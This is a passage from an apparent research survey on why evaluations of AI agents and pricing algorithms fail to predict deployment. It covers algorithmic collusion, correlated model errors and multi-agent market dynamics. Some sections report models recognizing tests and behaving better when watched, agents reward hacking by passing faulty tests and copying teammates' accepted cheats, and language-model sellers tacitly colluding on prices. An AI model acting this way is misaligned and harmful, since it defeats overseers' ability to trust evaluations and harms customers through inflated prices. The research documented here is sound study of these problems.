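*Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) defends forecasts that hold people's beliefs fixed, citing Leeper and Zha's point that people may not notice a modest policy change. That defense is weaker for AI agents that companies retrain automatically, since retraining can adapt them to a change that nobody has noticed.

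Suppose a new opponent raises a tactic's success rate from 50 to 51 percent. A person who sees 20 cases cannot detect this. Over a million cases, the standard error is only 0.05 percentage points, so the difference is detectable and can affect the learner's next update. A rare opponent will usually have a small effect because it contributes little to the training data. But the learner need not have a threshold below which it doesn't change at all, unlike an owner who won't bother to switch agents for a gain of 0.09 points per match.

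#### Copies that move together

Economists can often ignore individual mistakes because they cancel out in large groups. Hadfield and Koh note that this requires the mistakes to average zero and to be independent, and that AI agents acting for consumers may satisfy neither condition. If each of $n$ agents makes an error with variance $\sigma^2$, and any two errors have a correlation of $r$, the variance of the average error is

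$$\sigma^2\left(r + \frac{1-r}{n}\right)$$

Suppose a thousand shoppers each estimate a fair price, and their errors have a standard deviation of 10 dollars. If the errors are independent, their average estimate is typically off by about 32 cents. If the shoppers are copies of one model and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average is typically off by about 7 dollars, and adding more copies hardly helps.

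Testing is affected too. With that correlation, testing 100 copies of one model is about as informative as testing two independent agents. Copies can also change their behavior together. A new message that persuades one copy may persuade most of the others on the same day, whereas a crowd of different people would respond more gradually.

We don't yet know how strongly the behavior of real copies of a model correlates. The Qwen players that alternated in step shared a history as well as their weights, so their matching moves don't isolate the effect of the weights. In Liu and colleagues' game, the 50 copies of GPT-5 gave noticeably different forecasts, but the average forecast was too low at low prices and too high at high ones. Private information and different instructions can therefore make copies differ without removing a bias they share. Demand is also concentrated. Demirer and colleagues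 found that even among firms that use several models, most give more than 90 percent of their work to one.

#### Replacing everybody at once

A developer can change the preferences of its AI agents almost overnight, which no government can do to the tastes of every household. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Fable 5.1 in September, and Fable 5.2 in November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Abrupt changes can also come from outside the company. Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* records that users lost access to both models on June 12, days after the launch, because of a US government export-control directive. Anyone whose agent ran on Fable 5 had to use something else until it returned in July.

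For the tester of a negotiating agent, these events are ordinary drift. They would upset a measured score, but they are not examples of Lucas's mechanism, because Anthropic did not release Fable 5.1, and the government did not withdraw Fable 5, in reaction to another company's agent. They are easier to deal with than a gradual change in people's expectations because the new version has a name and a release date. A tester can rerun the same test with the new model in the population, whereas an economist may need years of data to show that behavior has shifted.

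### Models that recognize a test

A test score can also fail to carry over to deployment because the model recognizes the test and acts differently, even if no other agent changes. Suppose an agent scores 30 in testing, 24 on its first day of use and 15 after three months. Its opponents have had little time to adapt by the first day, so the initial drop of 6 points more likely comes from the agent recognizing the test or from an unrepresentative test population. Adaptation by opponents could explain the later drop of 9 points.

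System cards from 2026 suggest that models often recognize tests. Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model's internal activity appears to largely distinguish tests from real use, with "only modest behavioral effects" so far. For Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic judged that awareness of being tested had shaped a substantive choice in 43 percent of its audit transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, notes that the card offers little to no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behavior. A small experiment in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, which peralice (2026) calls very tentative, suggests that the effect can be large. When one added line described a task designed to tempt models into cheating as part of a benchmark, Fable 5.2 cheated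 in 7 percent of attempts instead of 34 percent. The same line reduced Fable 5.1's cheating only from 57 to 53 percent. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that the absence of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists the possibility that models recognize tests more often than the company believes.

If the test population consists of language models, they too may recognize the test and behave better than usual. An agent could then score well because of how its opponents behaved, and perform worse as soon as it is deployed, even though the agent itself has not changed.

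## Pricing algorithms that meet rivals they did not train with

A researcher can save the decision rule a pricing algorithm has learned and run it first against the rival it trained with, then against one it did not train with. The algorithm, the product and the customers stay the same, so a consistent difference in prices must come from the new rival. With deployed language models, several things usually change together, so it is harder to tell which one caused a change in behavior.

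Competition authorities care about these experiments because the law on price fixing mostly targets agreements between sellers. If two algorithms separately learn that high prices are profitable, customers can lose as much as they would to a cartel, but there is no agreement to prosecute.

### Two sellers and the collusion index

Most of this work builds on an experiment by Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020). Two sellers with similar products set their prices at the same moment, round after round, and each customer buys from one of them or from neither. Under *logit demand*, a standard formula for such choices, seller 1's share of the customers is

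$$q_1 = \frac{e^{(a-p_1)/\mu}}{e^{(a-p_1)/\mu}+e^{(a-p_2)/\mu}+1}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the prices, $a$ is the quality of both products, and $\mu$ measures how much customers' tastes differ. When $\mu$ is close to zero, nearly everyone who buys chooses the cheaper product.

When $a$ is 2, $\mu$ is 0.25 and the cost per unit is 1, the Nash equilibrium price in a single round is 1.47, and each seller earns 0.223 per potential customer. A monopolist that owned both products would charge 1.92 for each and earn 0.337 per potential customer on each. Two rivals could each earn the same by charging 1.92, but if one then cut its price to 1.66, it would earn 0.41 and the other only 0.20. The sellers therefore face a version of the prisoner's dilemma in every round.

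The *collusion index* places the sellers' average profit $\bar r$ on a scale between these two outcomes:

$$C = \frac{\bar r - r^N}{r^M - r^N}$$

Here $r^N$ is the profit in the one-round Nash equilibrium and $r^M$ is the monopoly profit. The index runs from 0 for sellers who compete fully to 1 for sellers who earn the monopoly profit. An average profit of 0.32 gives an index of 0.85.

The algorithms use *Q-learning*, a simple kind of trial-and-error learning. Each keeps a table of estimated future profits, with one entry for every combination of last round's two prices and the price it could charge now. With 15 possible prices, that makes 3,375 entries. After charging $p$ in situation $s$, earning $r$ and arriving in situation $s'$, the algorithm updates one entry:

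$$Q(s,p) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,p) + \alpha\,[\,r + \delta \max_{p'} Q(s',p')\,]$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far one result moves the estimate, and $\delta$ is the weight on future profit. At first the algorithm picks prices at random, so that it tries them all. Random choices then become rarer, until the algorithm always charges the price with the highest entry.

Pairs that trained together reached an index of about 0.85 in the main experiment, although they could not communicate and nobody had told them to collude. To find out what kept prices high, Calvano and colleagues forced one seller to cut its price for a round. The other cut its price in response, and in most cases both returned to the old level after 5 to 7 rounds. The seller that cut first lost money overall in more than 95 percent of cases. When the algorithms had no memory of past prices, and so could not punish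 a cut, their profits were only slightly above the competitive level.

Training took from about 400,000 rounds to several million, depending on how much the algorithms experimented. Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, put the figure at around 1.5 million. For a seller that changes its price every 15 minutes, that many rounds would take about 43 years. A firm would therefore have to train its algorithm in a simulated market before using it, and the simulated rival it trains against won't be the one it later meets.

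### Replacing the rival

Calvano and colleagues paired trained pricing algorithms with rivals they had not trained with. The index fell from 0.85 to about 0.20, then recovered to slightly below its original level in less than a tenth of the original training time. Because the algorithms kept learning during the test, it doesn't show how their original rules would have performed without further learning.

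In *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2021) separated the two effects by switching learning off after training. They trained 250 pairs of algorithms at each of eight cost levels, from 1.0 to 1.7, with 20 possible prices. Quality rose with cost, so the attainable profits were the same at every level, but the prices that earned them differed. They then matched one algorithm from each of two pairs, starting from a random point, and measured the index over the first 1,000 rounds. In the simplest case, the two pairs' training had differed only in the random numbers used.

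| Rival | Learning | Collusion index |
|---|---|---|
| Training partner | Completed | 0.70 to 0.87 |
| Stranger, same costs | Off | About 0 |
| Stranger, different costs | Off | 72% lower than in training, on average |
| Stranger, different costs | On, after prices settle | About 0.65 to 0.85 |

With learning off, pairs of algorithms that had the same costs but had not trained together still priced competitively, even after they were given more time and their behavior settled. Oddly, pairs that had not trained together kept somewhat more of the index when their costs differed. But most of the remaining gain went to the lower-cost seller, so a positive index doesn't necessarily mean that both sellers are gaining.

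With learning off, collusion collapses only because the algorithms face different rivals, which is a composition shift. With learning on, the algorithms also adjust their pricing rules to the new rivals, and this response shift brings most of the collusion back. A tester who tried new rivals but kept every pricing rule fixed would have concluded that these algorithms were harmless.

The recovery matters more when sellers change their prices more often. Luo and colleagues, summarizing the earlier re-matching tests, say it takes roughly 40,000 rounds. That is about 14 months at one price change every 15 minutes, or four weeks at one a minute. Eschenbaum and colleagues consider the recovery too slow to be feasible in practice, which seems right for a shop that reprices daily but less certain for a fast online market.

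### Overfitting to a partner

A model *overfits* when it learns peculiarities of its training data that don't hold elsewhere. Here, a pricing algorithm learns the peculiarities of the seller it trained with. Many patterns of punishment can support the same high price, and the one a pair of algorithms learns depends on chance events during training.

Suppose two pairs of pricing algorithms have both learned to charge 1.90. If anything disturbs the first pair, both sellers drop to 1.60 and return to 1.90 only after a round in which both charge 1.60. The second pair follows the same rule, but with 1.50 in place of 1.60. If a seller from the first pair now meets one from the second, then from a random start, one will usually go to 1.60 and the other to 1.50. They will keep charging those prices indefinitely, because neither seller returns to 1.90 unless both charge the same low price. This couldn't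 be predicted from the price records at the end of training, since both pairs were charging 1.90 every round.

Eschenbaum and colleagues found this kind of variety when they traced where a pair's prices would lead from every possible starting point. One pair returned to its high price from all of them. Another pair had settled at the same price in training, but it returned there from only some starting points and got stuck elsewhere from the rest. When the researchers combined one seller from each pair, the new pair could reach several outcomes, none of which was the price both sellers had charged in training.

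### Algorithms that ignore their rivals

If an algorithm overfits because it reacts to its rival's prices in too much detail, hiding those prices should help. Eschenbaum and colleagues retrained the algorithms so that each received only its own last price, which reduced the number of situations it could distinguish from 400 to 20. At the higher cost levels, these algorithms also learned to charge high prices. When they met rivals they had not trained with, the index was almost the same as in training at every cost level. Further learning made them less profitable.

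However, the strangers in this test had the same restriction. A seller that can't see its rival's price can't punish a price cut, and once its learning is off, a cut doesn't change its behavior. In the earlier example, a rival could charge 1.66 against a seller fixed at 1.92 and earn 0.41 every round. High prices that persist after a change of partner may therefore still collapse when one seller looks for a best response.

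Wu and Zeevi (2026), in *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing*, examined what happens when sellers can choose whether to take rivals' prices into account. Their sellers learn by fitting a straight line to noisy sales data. In one of their examples, a seller that charges $p$ while its rival charges $p'$ sells $2.5 - p + 0.4p'$ units on average. An *oblivious* seller ignores $p'$ and fits its sales to its own price alone. The slope it finds is

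$$-1 + 0.4\,\rho$$

where $\rho$ is the amount by which the rival's price tends to rise when its own price rises by 1. If the two prices happen to move in step, $\rho$ is 1 and the slope is −0.6. Customers then look less sensitive to price than they are, and the seller charges 2.08, which is exactly what two colluding sellers would choose. If the prices move independently, the slope is −1 and both sellers end up at the competitive price of 1.56. The fitted line is a reduced-form relation of the kind Lucas criticized, since its slope depends on how the rival sets its price.

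Oblivious sellers can thus reach collusive prices by mistake. In Wu and Zeevi's simulations, this happened mainly when both sellers experimented with their prices to the same degree. When one experimented much more than the other, prices clustered around the competitive level.

An *informed* seller, which includes the rival's price in its estimates, can also exploit an oblivious one. Against a rival that stays at 2.08, it would charge 1.67 and earn 2.78 per round, compared with 2.60 if both charged 2.08. The rival would earn 2.26, less than the 2.44 it would earn under full competition. Wu and Zeevi prove that, under certain conditions, prices in a mixed market approach the competitive level in the long run and informed sellers earn more than oblivious ones. The only equilibrium in their model is a market in which every seller is informed and prices are competitive.

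Wu and Zeevi's result weakens a warning by Eschenbaum and colleagues that firms could achieve lasting collusion by agreeing, perhaps tacitly, on how to design their algorithms. Firms could reach such an agreement, but each would have a reason to break it by looking at its rivals' prices. However, Wu and Zeevi's sellers, unlike Q-learners, maximize only the next round's profit and never threaten to punish anyone, so the result doesn't rule out collusion that rests on punishment.

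### When each seller chooses its algorithm

In most of these experiments, both sellers also use the same settings, such as the learning rate. In *Beyond Human Intervention*, Grondin, Charpentier and Ratz (2025) found that algorithms with different settings rarely reach an outcome in which they all earn more than the competitive profit. Algorithms that also learned to model their rivals could restore that outcome.

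Luo and colleagues went further by letting each seller choose what kind of algorithm to use. They trained 1,000 Q-learning algorithms in pairs, then measured how well each did with its training partner and against a rival playing the best response to it. They grouped the algorithms by these results. "Colluding" algorithms did well with their partner but were easy to exploit, while "robust" ones did well in both tests. "Less colluding" algorithms gained little from their partner but were harder to exploit than the colluding ones. Each seller chose a group and a learning rate and received a random algorithm from that group, which then played 10,000 rounds against an algorithm it had not trained with. The researchers used the average profits from every combination to look for Nash equilibria in the sellers' choices, a method called empirical game-theoretic analysis.

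When both sellers had a cost of 1, collusion returned. In one equilibrium, both chose colluding algorithms with a learning rate of 0.5, and the index reached about 0.7. In another, they chose at random between those algorithms and robust ones that learned more slowly, and the index reached about 0.5. At one price change every 15 minutes, 10,000 rounds take about three months. Collusion may have returned faster than in the earlier re-matching test because the learning rate was 0.5 instead of 0.15. The tables also started from optimistic estimates, which led the algorithms to try high prices.

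The index was lower when the seller's estimates were pessimistic, as if it expected its rival to compete. A limit of 3,000 rounds also reduced collusion, because sellers had less time to adapt and chose robust algorithms from the start. The results also depend on which algorithms are available. When Luo and colleagues offered only colluding and robust algorithms, with learning rates between 0.3 and 0.7, the equilibrium moved to robust ones and the index was around 0.4.

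#### Unequal costs

Calvano and colleagues found that collusion largely survives a difference in costs. Even when one seller's cost was half the other's, algorithms that trained together reached an index of 0.76. In Luo and colleagues' experiment, collusion did not last when the costs were 1 and 0.8. The algorithms had trained at those costs, so unfamiliar conditions can't explain why the two results differ.

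The sellers' choices of algorithm explain this result. At a given price, winning a customer from the rival is worth 0.2 more to the low-cost seller than to the high-cost seller, so the low-cost seller has more reason to undercut. In equilibrium, it mostly chose less collusive algorithms that hardly adapted. The high-cost seller responded with slow-learning algorithms, mostly robust ones, to avoid being exploited. Calvano and colleagues gave both sellers the same learning method and settings, so their low-cost seller could not choose a more competitive algorithm.

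#### A different learning method

Luo and colleagues repeated the exercise with *UCB* (upper confidence bound), a method that tracks the average profit from each price and adds a bonus to prices it has rarely tried. When all sellers used UCB, they colluded more than the Q-learners did. But a Q-learning algorithm that started with a random table, which had done badly against trained Q-learners, was a best response to most of the UCB strategies and became part of the equilibrium once it was among the options. Testing UCB sellers only against each other would therefore have overestimated both their profits and how long their collusion would last.

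### Language models as sellers

The slow training that makes Q-learning impractical doesn't protect customers from language models, which don't need a million rounds of practice. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) placed two language-model agents in a similar market. They told each agent to maximize its firm's long-run profit, but did not mention collusion or describe the demand formula. The agents quickly settled on prices above the competitive level.

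Small differences in the wording of the agents' instructions changed how far prices rose above the competitive level. One version repeated that the agent should focus on long-run profit, and a second pointed out that a lower price could increase sales. Prices exceeded the competitive level under both, but the first version brought profits close to the monopoly level. Agents given the first version also wrote more about avoiding price wars. To test whether this reasoning affected prices, Fish and colleagues reset the simulation to an earlier point and replaced an agent's notes with text from other runs that advised against a price war. The agent then charged substantially more.

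Fish and colleagues report that the result also holds when the firms use different kinds of pricing agents, and with the newer model GPT-5.2. Luo and colleagues could not reproduce it with GPT5-mini. Given similar instructions and no record of earlier play, that model charged the competitive price unless the starting prices were already high. The smaller GPT5-nano mostly charged the competitive price from the start, whatever rival it faced. The findings may differ because the original models were no longer available to Luo and colleagues, or because of details of the market, such as their sellers having only four prices to choose from.

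GPT5-mini behaved very differently when its context contained a history of play. Luo and colleagues compared six combinations of history and instructions in games of 50 rounds. Two of the combinations formed equilibria with almost full collusion. In one, the model had seen games against a robust Q-learning algorithm. In the other, it had seen games against tit-for-tat and was advised to predict its rival's strategy and respond to it. An agent of this second kind could rebuild cooperation after a long stretch of competitive pricing by repeatedly trying the high price, but only with some rivals.

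All six sellers had the same weights. Training with a partner changes a Q-learner's table of estimates, but here it changes the text that the model reads before it sets a price. A tester who gave the right model an empty history would therefore be measuring a different seller. Six combinations are also a small sample of the instructions that firms might write, so the experiment shows that collusion can be stable among such agents but not how common it would be.

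### Errors in both directions

Calvano and colleagues suggested that competition authorities could demand a firm's algorithm and test it in a simulated copy of the firm's market, which is impossible with a human manager. The result will depend on the rival they simulate. If they use the rival the algorithm trained with, an index of 0.85 will exaggerate the harm it can do when it first meets real competitors. If they use an unfamiliar rival and switch learning off, they may find an index near zero and miss collusion that would develop within months of release.

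The firm itself can make the first of these mistakes. If it expected to earn a profit of 0.32 per customer, as its algorithm did in training, but earned only the competitive profit of 0.223 against real rivals, its profit would be 30 percent below the forecast.

An authority could also compare how algorithms behave with and without their training partners to look for prior coordination between firms, which neither test reveals separately. Luo and colleagues found that algorithms trained together could exceed an index of 0.8 with hardly any adjustment, while algorithms trained separately had to change their rules first. They suggest that unusually little adjustment might be a sign of such coordination.

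Evidence from real markets is still scarce. In a 2024 study of German gas stations, Stephanie Assad and colleagues found that in places with two or three stations, pricing software raised margins only if every station adopted it. Grondin and colleagues caution that such studies cannot separate collusion from better pricing models that firms may have introduced at the same time. But a better model should have helped a station even if its neighbor had not adopted one, so the pattern suggests that interaction between the algorithms mattered.

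## Language-model agents among changing counterparts

Because a language model responds to what it reads, it may behave differently in a group than alone, even before any other agent has reacted to it.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, measured this with programming problems that an honest agent could not fully solve, because one test for each problem required a wrong answer. The instructions told agents not to tailor their code to the tests, and to stop and explain if they could not finish the task. An agent counted as cheating if it got past the faulty test anyway, for example by writing code that returned the wrong answer. Researchers call this *reward hacking*, earning a good grade by exploiting a flaw in the grading.

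Copies of OpenAI's model gpt-5.6-luna cheated 7 percent of the time when they worked alone. Vaid then put them in teams with a shared record that showed everyone's submissions and whether an automatic check had accepted or rejected each one. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated too, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work.

The teammates do not explain the whole rise from 7 to 94 percent. The team instructions also contained an extra sentence, which told agents that code passing the visible tests counts as accepted. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33 percent of team members already cheated. Later experiments separated the two influences:

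| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| The task alone | 7% |
| The task and the sentence about acceptance | 44% |
| One accepted cheat in the record | 96% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |

In this experiment, the agent's behavior changed even though its weights stayed the same and nobody was reacting to it. Only the text it read was different. A tester who knew only the solo rate would also underestimate how likely a team is to produce a first cheat. In teams of 16 agents that each cheat 7 percent of the time, independently of one another, 69 percent of teams will contain at least one cheater. The cheat passes the tests and is labeled as accepted in the record, and the other agents can copy it in the next round.

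A low cheating rate before exposure did not predict a low rate afterward. With no cheat in the record, gpt-4.1 cheated 9 percent of the time and gpt-5.6-terra 17 percent. One accepted cheat in the record raised those rates to 86 and 58 percent, respectively.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the latest code of six neighbors, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 others always submitted honest code. On one programming problem, cheating among the remaining agents rose from 11 percent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 percent three rounds later. Agents with a cheating neighbor cheated 44 percent of the time, and the others 2 percent. Each agent that started to cheat changed what its own neighbors saw, so a single planted agent could affect agents it had no contact with.

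Some measurements did carry over. On a second programming problem, none of the 3,055 agents in the networks cheated (counting each agent once per round). Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see an accepted cheat, so a solo test would have correctly predicted its behavior in a team. The influence of an accepted cheat on gpt-5.6-luna depended on the text staying in view. Within one conversation, 70 percent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem, compared with 32 percent of agents that started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figure was 39 percent.

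### When users move between agents

Users also change an agent's environment, because those who get bad results try something else. Kim, Salemi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Agents under Simulated AI Marketplace Dynamics*, ranked seven models on 500 factual questions, then let ten simulated users choose among them. At each step, five users received a question and picked a model based on their current preferences, with a little random exploration. They then adjusted their preference for that model based only on whether its answer was correct.

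Six models competed for 100 steps, and a seventh joined for the next 100. In one simulation the late entrant was Qwen3, which had the highest score on the questions. In the other it was DeepSeek V3.2, which had a middling score. The table gives each model's share of the questions in the second 100 steps, next to the share it would have had in proportion to its score:

| Model | Score | Proportional share (%) | Share when Qwen3 entered late (%) | Share when DeepSeek entered late (%) |
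|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 60.2 | 28.9 | 36.0 | 57.8 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 42.5 | 20.4 | 29.4 | 15.8 |
| Llama 3.3 | 27.7 | 13.3 | 5.6 | 4.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 27.6 | 13.2 | 11.6 | 12.0 |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.2 | 9.2 | 4.4 | 2.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 16.8 | 8.1 | 6.6 | 3.2 |
| GPT-OSS | 14.4 | 6.9 | 6.4 | 4.2 |

Both markets contained the same seven models by then, so Qwen3's two shares differ because of users' experiences in the first 100 steps, or because of chance. Chance could matter considerably, since each of the ten users makes about a tenth of all choices. The 36 percent also includes the steps just after Qwen3 entered, when hardly any users had tried it, so a longer simulation might narrow the gap.

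The proportional share is only a baseline for comparison. A user who knew all the scores would always choose Qwen3, so it is unsurprising that users who learn from experience gave it more than 28.9 percent.

The benchmark's top two models, Qwen3 and Kimi K2.5, also finished first and second in both markets. The benchmark was much less useful for ranking the other models. Llama 3.3 had the third-highest benchmark score but came sixth in one market and fourth in the other. In both markets, the last four models were within 2.2 points of each other.

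The arrival of the seventh model is a composition shift, and the users' changing preferences are a response to the answers they got. Kim and colleagues did not simulate any response from the companies behind the rival models. In a real market, a company whose model lost half its users would probably cut the price or release a better version.

#### Agents that deal with one another

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined users who move between agents that also play against each other. The researchers had six models play four games like the prisoner's dilemma, in every possible combination. Without added rules, the newer models nearly always defected. Three arrangements made cooperation more common: repeated play with the same partner, a mediator that acts for players who delegate their decision to it, and contracts that pay players for certain actions.

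Tewolde and colleagues first scored each model in an even mix of all six. They then simulated users who gradually move to the models that earn more, and scored each model against the population that resulted. No model changed how it played, so this is purely a composition shift. In the table, 0 is what players earn if everyone defects and 1 what they earn if everyone cooperates. (Contracts can move earnings from one player to another, so a score can exceed 1.)

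| Model | Repetition: even mix | Repetition: after users moved | Mediator: even mix | Mediator: after users moved | Contracts: even mix | Contracts: after users moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, with reasoning | 0.63 | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.99 | 1.06 | 0.98 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, without reasoning | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 1.14 | 1.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.62 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.80 |
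| GPT-5.2 | 0.59 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4o | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.37 |

The scores changed considerably, but the order of the models changed little. The rank correlation between the two columns, which would be 1 if the order stayed the same, is 0.89 for repetition, 0.83 for the mediator and 0.94 for contracts. A buyer who picked a model by its score in the even mix would usually have picked a good one for the later population too.

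These are averages over four games, and single games were less predictable. In a game about contributing to a common pool, played with contracts, Qwen3-30B was second best in the even mix and second worst after users had moved. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved under contracts because it had sometimes been too generous to GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B, which occasionally defected and then lost users.

The ranking was much less stable when the same six models changed partners every round. Each player could see its new partner's recent history, yet the average score fell from 0.59 to 0.32. It fell further, to 0.23, when players could also see the histories of that partner's earlier partners. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning went from the highest score to the lowest, and Qwen3-30B from fifth place to first. The averages have margins of error of 0.06 to 0.16, so the exact order is uncertain. But the overall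 fall shows that a test with one fixed partner can greatly overestimate how well the same models will cooperate when partners keep changing. Tewolde and colleagues also found that models cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no history yet.

### When agents inherit strategies

Users can also keep a model and change its instructions, perhaps by copying someone whose agent is doing well. *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) is an early simulation of this. Twelve agents started with 10 units each and met in pairs. One agent in each pair could give units away, and the other received twice that amount. If a donor gives up 5 units, the group gains 5, but the donor loses unless its good reputation leads others to give to it later. After 12 rounds, the richer half survived, and six new agents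 read the survivors' strategies before writing their own. The simulation ran for ten generations.

Societies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents earned the most, followed by those of Gemini 1.5 Flash and then GPT-4o. Cooperation increased over the generations with Claude, did not reliably increase with Gemini, and decreased with GPT-4o. A test of the first generation could not have shown these trends. Societies of the same model also developed differently from run to run, partly because their first members happened to write different strategies.

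Successful strategies may have spread because their owners survived, or the models may have drifted in one direction whenever they rewrote a strategy, regardless of who survived. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, added a condition without selection to distinguish between these two explanations for the trends.

Each population had 20 agents, all running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 with slightly different instructions. In each of 25 rounds, every agent solved an arithmetic problem and earned 100 units for answering. In one market, a wrong answer cost 500 units, so an agent had to be right 80 percent of the time to break even. In the other, wrong answers cost nothing, but the agent paid one unit for each *token* (a word or part of a word) it wrote, so it broke even at 100 tokens per round. Agents started with 1,000 units. When one went bankrupt,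 a new agent replaced it, using a rewritten copy of the instructions from one of the five most profitable agents.

The original agents answered 37 percent of the problems correctly in both markets. By the last round, accuracy was 94 percent in the market that penalized errors and 10 percent in the market that charged for tokens. The original agents used about 309 tokens per answer, so they lost 209 units a round in the second market and would have gone bankrupt within five rounds. Terse agents lasted longer but skipped the written working that a correct answer usually required.

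In the condition without selection, Pilgrim and colleagues replaced two agents at random each round, and accuracy rose from 38 to 67 percent. That rise could be chance, but it is about half as large as the rise in the market that punished errors, so rewriting alone may explain part of the improvement there. Rewriting alone cannot explain the fall to 10 percent, because accuracy rose in the condition without selection.

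The agents in this experiment learned nothing; they had no memory, received no feedback and did not know that they could go bankrupt. The market changed only which instructions were common, so this was a composition shift. Even so, a tester could not have corrected for it by reweighting the scores of the first 20 agents, because most of the instructions in use at the end did not exist at the beginning.

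#### Newer models and larger groups

In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) tested whether newer models still favor cooperation under selection. Four models, prompted in three styles, wrote aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. A simulation then started with 12 agents and repeatedly replaced one with a copy of another until only one type remained. Higher-earning agents were more likely to be copied.

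When the three types started in equal numbers, cooperative agents won most often in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and prompt, and neutral agents narrowly led in the other two. When two-thirds of the agents started as aggressive and 10 percent of moves went wrong by accident, aggressive agents took over in 52 to 77 percent of runs.

A type that starts with two-thirds of the places would win 67 percent of the time even if earnings made no difference, so these results don't by themselves show that cooperation collapsed. Aggressive agents exceeded that figure in only three of the 12 combinations. Without accidental moves, they won between 12 and 65 percent of runs. Cooperation therefore kept its advantage in a mostly hostile population, but frequent errors largely removed it.

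The strategies in this experiment are fixed code, so a tester with the results of every pairing could calculate all these outcomes without running the agents again. Real owners would also write new strategies once they saw which were winning.

*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) reports worse outcomes in larger groups. It simulated users who copy successful setups in three games about shared resources or shared risks, using Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini. Selfish strategies came to dominate all three games in large groups, but in groups of four, competition between groups partly preserved cooperation in two of the games.

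The two studies use different games, which probably explains part of the disagreement. A player in a pair can stop cooperating with a partner who cheats. Free riders in a large group are harder to punish, because a player who withholds its contribution also hurts the honest members. The larger simulation also assumes that users care only about payoffs. Brand loyalty or switching costs would slow the spread of selfish strategies but would not necessarily stop it.

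### Opponents that learn about the agent

Few of these experiments include opponents that learn to exploit the agent under test. Rock-paper-scissors is a simple way to study such opponents, because the only safe strategy is to choose at random with equal probability, which wins a third of the time against anyone. Suppose a player chooses rock 40 percent of the time and the other two moves 30 percent each. The player still wins a third of rounds on average against a bot that cycles through the three moves. But a bot that detects the preference for rock will always play paper, and the player will then win 30 percent of rounds and lose 40 percent.

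*Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) compared 411 people with four language models in 300-round games against bots. Seven of the fifteen bots followed a fixed rule, such as playing the move that beats the opponent's last one, 90 percent of the time. The other eight used patterns in the opponent's moves to predict the next one, then played to beat it.

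People won well over a third of their rounds against the simpler fixed bots, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.1 won more. Neither people nor models did much better than chance against the most complex fixed bot. Against the second and third most complex, people stayed near chance, but those three models did better. The fourth model, GPT OSS 120B, got worse as the games went on.

Win rates were mostly lower against the adaptive bots. People and GPT OSS 120B won less than a third of their rounds against the two hardest bots, so they would have done better by choosing at random. The three stronger models won slightly more than a third.

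The same three models beat people against both kinds of bot, but their level of success differed between the two. The comparison with people is also slightly unfair because participants, unlike the models, were told that the bots' strategies were fixed, which was misleading for the bots that adapt.

Wang and colleagues then searched for short computer programs that predicted each player's moves. The best program for people tracked how often the opponent had played each move. The programs for the two Gemini models also took the opponent's previous move into account, and the one for GPT-5.1 used the previous two. None of the programs accounted for the opponent modelling the player in return. The programs may not match how the models actually decide, but they would explain why even the strongest players barely beat the hardest adaptive bots.

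#### Bargaining on a live platform

In economic games with conversation, opponents can react to what a player says as well as what it offers. In *How Behavioral Structure Shapes Agent Strategy in Language-Based Economic Games*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) entered five agents on GLEE, a live competition platform, and collected 298,357 games over 15 days in August 2026. In bargaining games, two players divide a sum of money; in negotiation games, they trade an item that each values privately; and in persuasion games, a seller repeatedly recommends products whose quality the buyer cannot see. The agents combined fixed rules with decisions by Claude Sonnet 5, and their design did not change during the evaluation.

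Zhang and colleagues classified opponents by their behavior. The most common profile was "hardline" in bargaining and negotiation, where it described 11 and 45 percent of opponents. In persuasion it was "assertive", at 17 percent. They then tested whether an agent did better against these opponents if it could use a summary of the game so far, including signs that the opponent was refusing to move. Scores are percentiles among comparable games:

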